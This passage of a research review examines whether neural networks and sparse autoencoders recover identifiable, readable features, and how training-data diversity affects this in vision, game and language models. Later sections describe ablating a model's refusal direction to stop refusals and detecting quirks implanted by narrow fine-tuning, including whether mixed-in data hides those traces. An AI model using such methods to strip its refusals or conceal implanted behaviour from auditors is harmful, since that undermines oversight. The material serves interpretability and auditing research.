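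Nielsen and colleagues use this to build pairs of networks that place each label's inputs in a separate cluster, with the clusters ordered differently in each network. As they lengthen the output weights, both networks become nearly certain of the same labels, and the order of the clusters affects the predictions less. In one series, the divergence between the two networks' predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the linear similarity of their representations never rose above 0.001, where 1 would be a perfect match.

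They found a related problem in networks trained normally on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One network placed trucks between automobiles and ships, while another placed them between automobiles and horses. The networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a linear similarity of only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the constructed pairs because the networks' predictions were not nearly equal, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The networks also had to arrange ten classes in only two dimensions. In tests on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

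In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) found a stricter measure that does give a guarantee. A *logit* is a label's score before the softmax. If two networks' logits are close enough on average, after subtracting each network's mean logit for each input, their last-layer representations must be close to linearly equivalent. This works because a difference in logits counts fully even when the label is very unlikely.

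If no probability falls below some minimum τ, a small KL divergence also limits the logit distance, but only very loosely. The squared logit distance is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. In the example with two agents, τ is 0.0001, so the limit is about 5,600, while the actual squared distance is about 4.8.

The choice of measure matters in *distillation*, where a student network learns to imitate a teacher. Nielsen and colleagues found that students trained to minimise KL divergence could match the teacher's predictions while losing concepts that linear probes could read in the teacher. Students trained to match logits preserved those concepts better. Ordinary classifiers and language models learn by minimising cross-entropy, which amounts to minimising KL divergence from the data. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee that these models approach the representation in the theorems,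 even when the data fully satisfy the spanning condition.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Hilton and colleagues varied the number of levels and rated features, whereas Koch and colleagues and Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied how often two usually paired factors appeared separately and recorded behaviour. A decisive experiment would vary both and measure features. For example, researchers could train CoinRun agents on 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 levels, with the coin placed randomly in 0%, 2%, 10% or 100% of them. Training five agents for each combination would take 80 runs. Koch and colleagues needed about 30 hours per run on one graphics processor, so the experiment would take about 2,400 processor-hours.

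Every agent would then see the same test screens, which would contain a coin, a long wall, both or neither. Researchers could use half the screens to write a description of each feature, then test whether the description predicts the feature's activity on the other half. They could also remove the feature and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as the description predicts. Untrained agents would provide a baseline, and linear probes on the last hidden layer would test for recovery as the theorists define it.

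If only the number of levels matters, agents trained on 100,000 levels should have a coin feature that works anywhere, even if the coin never moved in training. If separation matters instead, no number of levels should produce such a feature when the coin never moves, but a modest number might be enough when it moves in 10% of them. The regression example suggests a mixture, with more levels helping only once the coin sometimes moves. Buzzsaws are a useful comparison because their positions already vary in ordinary levels. Their features should improve with the number of levels but depend much less on where the coin is.

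Moving the coin also changes the task, since the agent may have to stop or turn back. A second version could instead leave the coin at the end and add long walls elsewhere, which would separate coins from walls without changing what earns a reward. If a feature for coins alone appeared even without the extra walls, the cause would have to be something other than separation in the data, such as the network's architecture.

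## From recovered subspaces to single readable features

Even when the training data separate every factor, most of the theorems recover the factors only up to a linear map, so someone inspecting individual neurons may find only mixtures of factors. Zhou and Klindt prove conditions for getting from such mixtures to single factors, and these concern network width, factor sparsity and training penalties at least as much as the variety of the data. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) face a practical version of the same problem, because two SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different features.

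### Two accounts of where labels come from

Zhou and Klindt use two models of the data. In the *generative* model, the label comes first, as when a person's decision to write a seven shapes the strokes. Every factor is positive and follows an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare. The label sets each factor's average. All classes are equally common, and the product of the factors' averages is the same in every class. For example, two factors might average 1 and 4 in one class and 2 and 2 in another. The labels depend on all n factors if the classes differ in enough directions, which takes at least n + 1 classes.

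In the *discriminative* model, the factors produce an input and someone then labels it, as when an annotator labels a photograph. The factors can follow any distribution, but the labels may depend on only some combinations of them. If sixteen factors affect the labels through eight independent weighted sums, the effective latent dimension is eight.

### Enough neurons and too few

Zhou and Klindt's linear result for networks with at least as many neurons as effective dimensions holds in both models. Their second theorem shows that with fewer neurons, the best encoder is nonlinear for all but exceptional choices of the labels' weights.

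The proof assumes that the best encoder is linear and derives a contradiction. With too few neurons, some combinations of factors produce zero activation in every neuron. The network must then give every label the same probability for all of these combinations, although the true probabilities vary. At an optimum, no small change to the activations can improve the predictions. Zhou and Klindt show that this condition can hold only if all labels have identical output weights, in which case the network gives all labels equal probability on every input. But a linear encoder can do better than that, so the assumed encoder was not optimal.

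They tested this with 8 latent dimensions, 64 labels, and encoders of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 neurons. With fewer than 8 neurons, a nonlinear encoder matched the true label probabilities better than a linear one. With 8 or 10, both encoders matched the probabilities almost perfectly. The pattern was the same for three distributions of the factors.

| Neurons | Best encoder for 8 latent dimensions | What a linear probe can recover | What single neurons represent |
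|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Generically nonlinear | At most half of the factors' variance | No guarantee |
| 8 | An invertible linear mixture | All eight factors | One factor each, under extra constraints |
| 10 | Linear in the eight dimensions that the classifier uses, unconstrained in the other two | All eight factors | No guarantee |

The figure of one half assumes uncorrelated factors with equal variance. Four numbers can then account for at most four eighths of the variance, however the encoder computes them. The experiment measured only how well the networks predicted the labels, so it doesn't show how much of each factor the narrow networks retained.

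### How broader data could make recovery worse

These theorems imply that adding new tasks to the training data can raise the effective dimension, because the tasks may depend on new factors, while adding more levels from one generator leaves it unchanged. Zhou and Klindt themselves do not apply the theorems to the diversity of training data.

Suppose a network with 10 neurons learns tasks that depend on four factors. At the optimum, a linear probe can recover those four. If the designer adds tasks until the labels depend on eight factors, the probe can recover all eight. If the designer then adds puzzles that depend on another four, the effective dimension rises to 12, more than the network's width, and the theorem no longer guarantees linear recovery of any factor, including the original four. This suggests that broader training helps until the effective dimension reaches the network's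 width and may do harm beyond that, unless the network grows too.

Language models could easily be past this point. They choose among tens of thousands of possible tokens, so the effective dimension could be far larger than the 768 dimensions of the last layer in the smallest GPT-2. But the theorem does not show how nonlinear the best encoder is. In the simulation, all eight directions mattered equally. If a few directions matter much more than the rest, as they may in real text, a network might represent those few almost linearly and distort only the others.

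The theorem also assumes that the factors can vary freely within some region. If only a few factors are ever active at once, their values never fill such a region, so the theorem doesn't apply. Recovering individual factors may then be possible, but this would need a separate proof.

### Small activations and single factors

Zhou and Klindt's third theorem, the axis-alignment result, applies to the generative model with exactly as many neurons as factors, and requires small, non-negative activations with a fixed spread. Suppose the coin's height c and the enemy's distance e are independent, and each has a mean and variance of 1 within a class. A neuron that outputs c has a mean square of 1² + 1 = 2. A neuron that outputs (c + e)/√2 has the same variance, but its mean is 1.41, so its mean square is 3. Keeping activations small therefore favours neurons that represent one factor.

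In simulations with five factors and 100 classes, networks recovered the factors almost perfectly up to a linear map. Whether single neurons matched single factors depended on *weight decay*, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. The table shows ten runs for each setting, scored by the mean correlation coefficient between neurons and factors.

| Weight decay | Runs that reached 0.90 | Median final score |
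|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 10 | 0.878 |
| 0.003 | 7 of 10 | 0.946 |
| 0.01 | 9 of 10 | 0.993 |
| 0.03 | 10 of 10 | 0.987 |

The data were equally diverse in every row, so diversity can't explain the difference. Without weight decay, the successful runs also needed more updates to reach 0.90, with a median of 640,000 compared with 133,500 at the strongest setting.

Zhou and Klindt then relaxed the theorem's assumptions one at a time, keeping the strongest weight decay. The score was still 0.968 when they gave the factors a correlation of 0.5 within each class, and also when they allowed negative activations. Allowing negative factors lowered it much more, to 0.770 when they flipped each factor's sign 10% of the time and to 0.049 when they flipped it half the time. This limits where the theorem applies, since many quantities can be either positive or negative, such as a character's horizontal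 velocity.

### More factors than neurons

If there are more factors than neurons, the factors can't each have their own neuron, but if few are active at once, we may still be able to work them out from the whole layer's activations. Suppose two neurons encode three positive factors. A coin produces activations along (1, 0), an enemy along (0, 1) and a wall along (1, 1). If only one factor is ever active at a time, the activations (2, 2) must mean a wall of strength 2. If two can be active together, (2, 1) might mean a coin of strength 2 and an enemy of strength 1, or a coin and a wall of strength 1 each.

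The fourth theorem's general condition is that, if at most k factors are active at once, no combination of 2k or fewer factors cancels out to zero in the activations. Otherwise, two different sets of active factors could produce the same activations. The theorem assumes that the labels depend on the factors only through weighted sums, and that the network has at least as many neurons as there are independent sums. If the weighted sums meet the cancellation condition, so do the activations of a network trained on the labels, and only one sufficiently sparse set of factors is consistent with those activations.

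Eight independent sums can support at most four factors active at once, however well the directions are arranged. The total number of factors can be much larger, so breadth may do less harm if it adds factors that are seldom active together. A corpus that includes both chess and chemistry has more factors than one with chess alone, but few texts involve both subjects. Even with sparse factors, the network still needs enough neurons for the effective dimension.

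Zhou and Klindt tested the theorem with 16 factors and 8 neurons. Ordinary linear regression recovered about half of the variance. Sparse regression that used the map from factors to activations recovered almost all of it, whether one, two or three factors were active. But researchers studying a real network do not know this map. *Dictionary learning*, which estimates the map from the activations alone, reached a mean correlation of about 0.86 with one active factor and did notably worse with two or three.

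SAEs are a form of dictionary learning, so they face the harder version of the problem. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that a wide enough SAE can recover every factor in the limit where factors are almost never active, if their directions don't overlap positively. Its simulations suggest that performance may fall well before the factors become dense.

### Weak tests on real networks and brains

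Zhou and Klindt tested an indirect prediction on real data. If two systems each have neurons that represent single factors, a readable neuron in one should have a close counterpart in the other. They scored each neuron's readability with an automated measure of how consistently the neuron responds to similar inputs, then found its strongest correlation with any neuron in a second system.

Among four vision models, more readable neurons had closer counterparts in all twelve comparisons. The pattern was weaker in three small language models, which the researchers tested on single words from Wikipedia instead of running text. In recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques, the correlations between readability and the closeness of the counterpart were 0.158 and 0.135, neither statistically significant (p = 0.0986 and p = 0.312).

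Even the stronger results could be explained without the theorems. Many networks may learn to detect the same simple, common patterns, and those patterns may also be easy for people to recognise. That alone would produce a correlation between readability and similarity across networks. The comparisons also don't vary the training data, so they can't show whether diversity makes neurons more readable.

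### SAEs that disagree about the features

If SAEs found a network's true features, SAEs with different random starting weights should find mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for those weights. They matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in another, once by the direction that detects the feature and once by the direction that reconstructs it. They called a feature *shared* if both matches gave the same partner, at an angle of roughly 45 degrees or less.

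By this definition, only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B. For smaller SAEs on the much smaller Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Larger SAEs agreed less, while longer training increased agreement. SAEs that use a penalty to keep activations sparse agreed more than *TopK* SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations.

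Many features that appeared in only one SAE were still easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it was active. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. Shared features had better descriptions on average, but a feature with a good description would not necessarily appear in a second run.

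In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared across runs. About 52% of features were *stable*, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Gerasimov and colleagues matched only the reconstructing directions and let several features match the same feature in another run.

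Unstable features activated less often than stable ones and tended to respond to the surface form of the text. Automated descriptions of them included the word "substring" 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features. Removing a set of unstable features also damaged the reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

The unstable features changed from run to run, but they spanned largely the same subspace. The SAEs seem to have learned different axes for the same region of the activations. This resembles linear identifiability without axis alignment, confined to one part of the layer.

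Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features their own generic directions and put the other 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the first 80 almost every time, while features for the crowded plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. But in GPT-2, the unstable features had an effective dimension roughly 60% as large as the layer's. Knowing that a feature lies in such a large subspace narrows it down much less than knowing it lies in a plane. The artificial example shows that the mechanism can produce instability, but not that it explains every unstable feature in a language model.

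As the training data increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. More text from the same source apparently wasn't enough to determine which axes were right.

### When two SAEs must agree

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and the same feature activations, apart from order and sign. This is relative identifiability, so two SAEs can agree and both be wrong, but if they disagree, at least one hasn't found the true features.

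Even when SAEs agree on the dictionary, they can activate different features for the same point. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5, and an SAE may use two at a time. It can reconstruct the point (3, 3) as 3 times the first plus 3 times the second, or as √5 times the third plus √5 times the fourth. Both reconstructions are exact, but they have no features in common. Nelson and colleagues prove more generally that some dictionaries always allow this kind of ambiguity.

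Their positive theorem rules out such choices with three conditions:

- The features active in any two typical inputs must be nearly perpendicular to one another.
- The combinations of active features must be *rich* enough. For any two features, there must be some chance that two random inputs have only the first in common. There must also be some chance that the first feature is active in one input and the second in the other, with no overlap at all.
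- For each set of features that occur together, their strengths must be *diverse*.

As the reconstruction error approaches zero, two SAEs that meet these conditions converge to the same dictionary and activations. The richness condition fails if two features always occur together, as features for French and legal language might if all the French text were about law.

The original proof's diversity condition was too weak. It required each set of features to have some batch of examples in which their strengths varied in every direction. The researchers found the problem after the paper's acceptance, when they translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

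For example, suppose two perpendicular features always occur together, with strengths that are either equal, such as (1, 1) and (2, 2), or opposite, such as (1, −1) and (2, −2). A batch with (1, 1) and (1, −1) varies in both directions, so it satisfies the original condition. But a second SAE could have one feature for the sum and another for the difference. It would reconstruct every input exactly, using only one feature for each, but would contain neither of the original features.

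The repaired condition requires the strengths to spread over a region with nonzero area or volume, not just a few lines. This rules out the second SAE in the example, so the theorem holds again. The correction matters for claims about diversity because data can vary in every direction overall and still not determine the features. In the example, adding more data on the same two lines would not help.

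Nelson and colleagues also redesigned TopK SAEs to bring them closer to the theorem. They allowed negative activations, penalised features that were active together without being perpendicular, and gave the encoder several steps instead of one. They measured agreement between two SAEs by matching their features, then dividing the number active in both by the number active in either.

| SAE | Agreement on artificial data | Agreement on Pythia 160M | Reconstruction error on Pythia 160M |
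|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| With negative activations | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| With all three changes | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

On artificial data with independent random features, the full method was almost perfectly reproducible. On the language model, it reconstructed the activations best, but its features were the least reproducible. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions. Alternatively, real activations may lack the structure built into the artificial data. Either way, low reconstruction error alone is poor evidence that an SAE has found the only correct features.

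### The model's data and the SAE's data

Two datasets affect what an SAE finds. The first is the language model's training data, which determines what the model's activations represent. The second is the text that researchers feed through the trained model to train the SAE. The diversity hypothesis is about the first, but many SAE experiments vary only the second.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024) shows how much an SAE's training data can matter. It compares two SAEs for Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chatbot whose activations contain a known "refusal direction", the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. One SAE was trained on the Pile, a large collection of general text, and the other on a million chatbot conversations. Both had 32,768 features and used the model's activations on 400 million tokens.

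The chat SAE had a feature that was active just before refusals. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 features to reconstruct the refusal direction better than a single chat SAE feature did. The most important of these Pile SAE features were hard to connect with refusal. One was often active at the end of the assistant's replies, and another on line breaks in text about chemistry. On 100 harmful requests, removing the chat SAE's best-matching direction from the model's activations was more effective at stopping refusals than removing the Pile SAE's.

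The model clearly represented refusal in both cases, so the Pile SAE's failure isn't evidence about whether the model's own training data were diverse enough. The likely explanation is the SAE's limited capacity. Harmful instructions are rare in the Pile, so using one of a fixed number of features to represent them improves the SAE's performance little. A network that is too narrow for its tasks has a similar problem, because broader data increase what must be represented without increasing capacity.

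The study also includes SAEs trained on the base version of Qwen, before chat training. An SAE trained on the base model's activations from chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations from the Pile. For this task, changing the SAE's data mattered more than changing the model. But the evidence comes from one small model, with a single SAE for each combination of model version and dataset.

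Medical text gave a similar result. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on activations from two Gemma 2 models, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. They report that these SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than Google's broadly trained SAEs for the same models, and had more specific and interpretable medical features, such as one for infectious mononucleosis. The advantage on medical text is partly to be expected, since each SAE in the refusal study reconstructed the kind of text it was trained on better than the other kind.

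A specialised SAE can still miss information that is easy to read directly from the activations. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model represents that a question is answerable. They found that probes on the model's activations could outperform SAE features, so linear recovery is again easier than finding a single readable feature.

Narrow data do not always make features more reproducible. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with two seeds on each of several datasets and measured the share of features that matched between seeds. For Pythia 2.8B, a model without instruction training, the share was 29% on text the model had generated, 22% on two instruction datasets, and 13% on a third. The instructions were narrower than ordinary text and also less familiar to the model, so either difference could explain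 the lower shares. In five other models, the share was usually at least as high on broad web text as on the model's own text. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of web text, though in the largest model the share was only about 9–11% on every dataset.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) separate the amount of data from its diversity. They compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller sizes, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well long before its individual features stabilize.

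They also prove that an SAE trained on a random part of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same features as the data grow, but only if the features are identifiable and training finds the best solution.

One experiment varied diversity by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a fixed number of activations, selected to be far apart from one another. Compared with random selection, this produced features with better automated descriptions in 79% of comparisons, but worse reconstruction. It is one of the few controlled results linking more diverse data to more readable features. But the selection also favoured unusually large activations, on average 19–29% larger than normal in Gemma 2 2B, so size rather than variety might explain the gain. The language model was the same throughout, so the improvement was in how well the SAE's features could be described, not in the model's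 own representations.

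## What changing the training data does to sequence and language models

Ghosh and colleagues varied only the SAE's data. To test the diversity hypothesis on language models, researchers have to train the models themselves on different data and then examine their internal features, which few have done. Most of the experiments use small models that learn routes, board games or geometry. They usually measure whether a probe can recover a known factor, which doesn't establish that a person could describe the model's features. No one appears to have varied the breadth of a language model's pretraining text and then scored how well descriptions of its features predict their activity.

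### Shortest routes and random routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi routes. Each route consisted of a starting intersection, a destination and a list of compass directions. The models learned to predict the next direction without a map. One training set contained shortest routes, another contained shortest routes after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third contained random walks.

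Nearly every turn the models predicted was legal, but this is weak evidence that they had learned the street map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

Their own tests use longer continuations. In the *compression* test, two routes reach the same intersection with the same destination, so any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the model after the first route. The model passes if it also gives every turn in those continuations a probability above 1% after the second route. In the *distinction* test, the two routes lead to different situations, so some continuations are legal after only one of them. Recall is the share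 of these differences that the model's predictions reproduce, and precision is the share of differences in the model's predictions that are correct.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Model parameters | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 89 million | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 31 million | 1.5 billion | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
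| Random | 91 million | 1.5 billion | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model also handled detours far better. It still produced valid routes 97% of the time when the researchers replaced half of its turns with random legal ones. The other two models produced no valid routes in the same test.

The random-walk model had the most training data, so the type of route isn't the only difference. But the noisy-route model was trained on about 11 times as many routes as the shortest-route model and was about 17 times as large, yet its scores were barely better. This suggests that the type of route mattered more than the amount of data.

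Random routes may help because they include turns that are legal but wasteful. A taxi taking the shortest route to a destination in the north seldom turns south, so data from shortest routes can't distinguish an illegal southward turn from a wasteful one. Similarly, CoinRun levels with a wall but no coin would separate the wall from the coin. The distinction test has the same ambiguity between illegal and wasteful turns, because a model that gives a legal but wasteful turn a probability below 1% loses recall even if it has learned that the street exists.

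### The map inside the random-walk model

Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes. The map contained impossible streets and flyovers, so they concluded that the model's picture of Manhattan was incoherent. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the same model's activations and found an accurate map. For each intersection, they computed a direction from the difference between average activations. At one layer, these directions identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy on new data. They also added an intersection's direction to the activations and then gave the model a move. For 76.6% of the streets they tested, the activations increased most along the direction for the correct next intersection.

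The model stores this map in superposition. It has 4,516 intersection directions, but 90% of their variance lies in 244 dimensions, so the directions overlap. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, so if the model confuses two of them, its next move will often still be legal.

The model's mistakes become serious when a taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. The signal for the current intersection then weakens, and interference from overlapping directions can make the signal for a wrong intersection stronger. These situations make up 0.1% of states in the training distribution, but 5.4% in the test that produced the incoherent map. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference restored much of the model's performance.

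The compression test has a similar weakness. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The activations indicated the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, yet 94 pairs failed the test. The test is also very strict. Suppose each of the 30 continuations has 40 turns and the model wrongly rejects one turn in 1,000. If the errors are independent, the model will pass only about 30% of the time (0.999 to the power of 1,200).

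These results concern the random-walk model, so they don't settle whether shortest routes produce a worse internal map. Only the probe scores in the table measure activations, and they differ much less than the behavioural scores. The experiment is good evidence that varied routes make a model more robust, but weaker evidence that they change how readable its features are.

### More games or more varied games

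The behavioural difference was even larger in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested one transformer trained on randomly generated legal games and another trained on championship games. The random-game model scored 0.98 for compression and the championship model scored 0.00. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the models' moves, the random-game model still produced legal games 97% of the time, while the championship model did so only 5% of the time.

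But the set of random games was also far larger, so the original comparison can't separate the effect of the games' variety from that of their number. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained models on different numbers of games and measured how often they made an illegal move when predicting two moves ahead. With 20,000 games, one version of GPT-2 had an error rate of 34.7% after training on championship games and 70.8% after training on random ones. With two million random games, its error rate was 29.0%, about the same as with the full championship set (28.1%). With all the random games, it fell to 5.2%. Championship games don't necessarily teach the rules better, because each model was tested on new games of the kind it had trained on, and strong players are more predictable than random ones.

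A chess experiment also measured internal features. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained transformers of the same size on six sets of games, then fitted linear probes to the last layer to predict what was on each square. The table shows the probes' accuracy, excluding empty squares that the probes correctly predicted to be empty.

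| Training games | Number of games | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 500,000 | 60.1% |
| Random | 2 million | 78.6% |
| Random | 10 million | 88.1% |
| High-quality games | 500,000 | 74.7% |
| Chess engine against other engines | 8 million | 88.6% |
| Human games from an online site | 16 million | 91.8% |

Training on more games from the same random generator, which increases sample coverage, made the board much easier to decode with a probe. This resembles the CoinRun trend, but every model made three passes through its data, so the models with more games also trained for longer. With 500,000 games, the narrower, high-quality set gave a better probe than the random games did. The researchers again tested each probe on games like those in its model's training set, so the random boards may have been harder to predict.

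Narrow data made the models look more reliable than they were. An adversary chose legal moves likely to cause an error in the model trained on online human games. It succeeded about 38% of the time after familiar openings, but 86% after 60 random moves.

The models also made illegal moves even when a probe could read the board from their activations. In a second attack on the models trained on large datasets, most of the illegal moves were illegal on the board that the probe recovered, so the activations contained the information needed to avoid them. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the recovered board has little causal role in most of the models. But their probes read only the last layer, where little computation remains that could use the board, and earlier layers might still depend on it.

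### One world, several tasks

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) varied the number of tasks while keeping the same latent factors, the coordinates of 5,075 real cities. A transformer received only the cities' code numbers and had to answer seven types of question, such as how far apart two cities are or whether the lines between two pairs of cities cross.

Models trained on one type of question arranged the cities very differently from one another, although a linear probe could recover the coordinates from most of the models. Park compared models using *centred kernel alignment*, a score that reaches 1 when two models' activations have the same pattern of similarities between cities. The average score rose with each added task, reaching about 0.85 in the middle layers of models trained on three tasks. Park compared only models with no tasks in common, so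 the similarity can't come from shared questions.

The activations of the model trained on all seven tasks were also arranged in a more readable way. Park plotted them along the directions in which they varied most, without using the coordinates, and a recognisable world map appeared. A person could find this map without already knowing what to look for, whereas using a probe requires that knowledge.

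This is probably the clearest support for the diversity hypothesis, if diversity means the number of tasks. The theorems don't fully explain the result. Enough distances between cities would determine the whole map except its position and orientation, so the distance task alone contains nearly all the information. Yet the distance models' representations were especially unlike the others. The extra tasks must have favoured one way of encoding the map over others that contained the same information.

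The model's well-organised, shared map of the original cities didn't ensure that new cities would join it. Park invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and trained the seven-task model further on one task, using questions that included the new cities. Training on angles enabled the model to use these cities in other tasks, but training on distances helped only with distances.

Adding tasks with conflicting rules gave a more mixed result. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers either on 20 million games of one Othello variant or on 40 million games split equally between two. They then looked for the directions that represent each square's contents under each set of rules. In the model trained on both standard Othello and a variant that flips fewer discs, the two games' directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means identical) in many layers. Editing the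 model's internal board with one game's directions worked nearly as well in the other game.

In another pair, both games had the same rules but different names for the squares. The two sets of directions were almost unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03. Rotating one set to fit the other raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions, so the model had learned the same structure separately for each game, in different orientations.

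The probes were somewhat less accurate on the models that learned two games, even though these models saw twice as many matches in total. All the models had the same width, so this fits the idea that adding tasks without adding neurons can make recovery harder. But the two-game models also predicted moves slightly less well, so they may just have learned each game less thoroughly.

### Changing the mix of pretraining text

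The closest experiments on language models vary the mixture of languages or the amount of one kind of content. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They varied the share of English from 90% to 20%, dividing the rest equally among the other languages. They also trained a model without English, on equal amounts of the other four languages.

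A *cross-layer transcoder* resembles an SAE, but uses its sparse features to predict the outputs of several layers. Harrasse and colleagues scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread across the five languages. The score is 0 for a feature active in only one language, 0.43 for one equally active in two, and 1 for one equally active in all five. For every mixture, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the output. The model trained without English followed the same pattern.

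The balance of languages therefore had little effect on whether features were shared. But even the mostly English mixture contained 10% other languages, so the experiment didn't test a model trained on only one language. A feature shared across five languages isn't necessarily easier to describe than one specific to French.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text, which developers normally remove, to the training data. They trained models with about one billion parameters on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for toxic posts. They then trained probes on each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, to detect toxic statements.

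The average probe was slightly more accurate in the model trained on the most 4chan text than in the model trained on none, by 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The model trained on the most 4chan text also had more heads with high accuracy, which matters because the researchers steer the model by editing its most accurate heads. Before steering, the models trained on toxic data produced more toxic text than the model trained without it. After steering they produced less, as long as the amount of toxic training data stayed below a certain level.

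Li and colleagues suggest that a rare concept has to share its direction with more common ones. They tested this in a tiny transformer with 12 features and four dimensions, measuring how closely each feature's direction aligned with its nearest neighbour's. As examples of a rare group of features became more common, those features' alignment with their nearest neighbours fell sharply, approaching the average for the rest.

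This supports the narrower claim that a model represents a concept more distinctly when its training data contain more examples of it, but doesn't establish that more diverse training data improve features in general. The models trained on 4chan text also had more training text overall, and the main comparison had no control with the same amount of extra, non-toxic text.

### Narrow fine-tuning leaves a readable mark

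In most experiments so far, more varied data either helped a little or made no difference. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, seems to give the opposite result. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 models that had been fine-tuned to change them in specific ways. Some had learned false facts about baking cakes, for example, and others to give risky financial advice.

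Researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, then averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens. When they translated these averages into words, 20–80% of the top 20 words were typically relevant to the fine-tuning topic. Adding the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text that resembled its fine-tuning data, even when the request was unrelated.

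An AI agent used the activation results to work out what the altered model had learned. After five exchanges with the original and altered models, it identified the general topic or behaviour in 91% of cases. An agent without the activation results did so in only 39% of cases, even with 50 exchanges. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no detectable trace.

Minder and colleagues then mixed web text into the data used to fine-tune the models on false facts. One web text for every ten fine-tuning examples was enough to weaken the traces substantially. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the general topic. But mixing also made the models, especially one version of Llama, learn the false facts less well, so weaker learning may explain some of the reduction in the traces.

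A later study, *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for this. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models, each to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. They then tried to detect each quirk from the model's activations on unrelated prompts.

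Their main detection tool was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In eight comparisons, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy twice, raised it twice and barely changed it four times. A method that translates activation differences directly into words gave moderate support to the earlier finding, but many of its results were too close to noise to use. Unrelated data therefore don't reliably hide a behaviour when the behaviour's strength is held constant.

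Other training choices had clearer effects:

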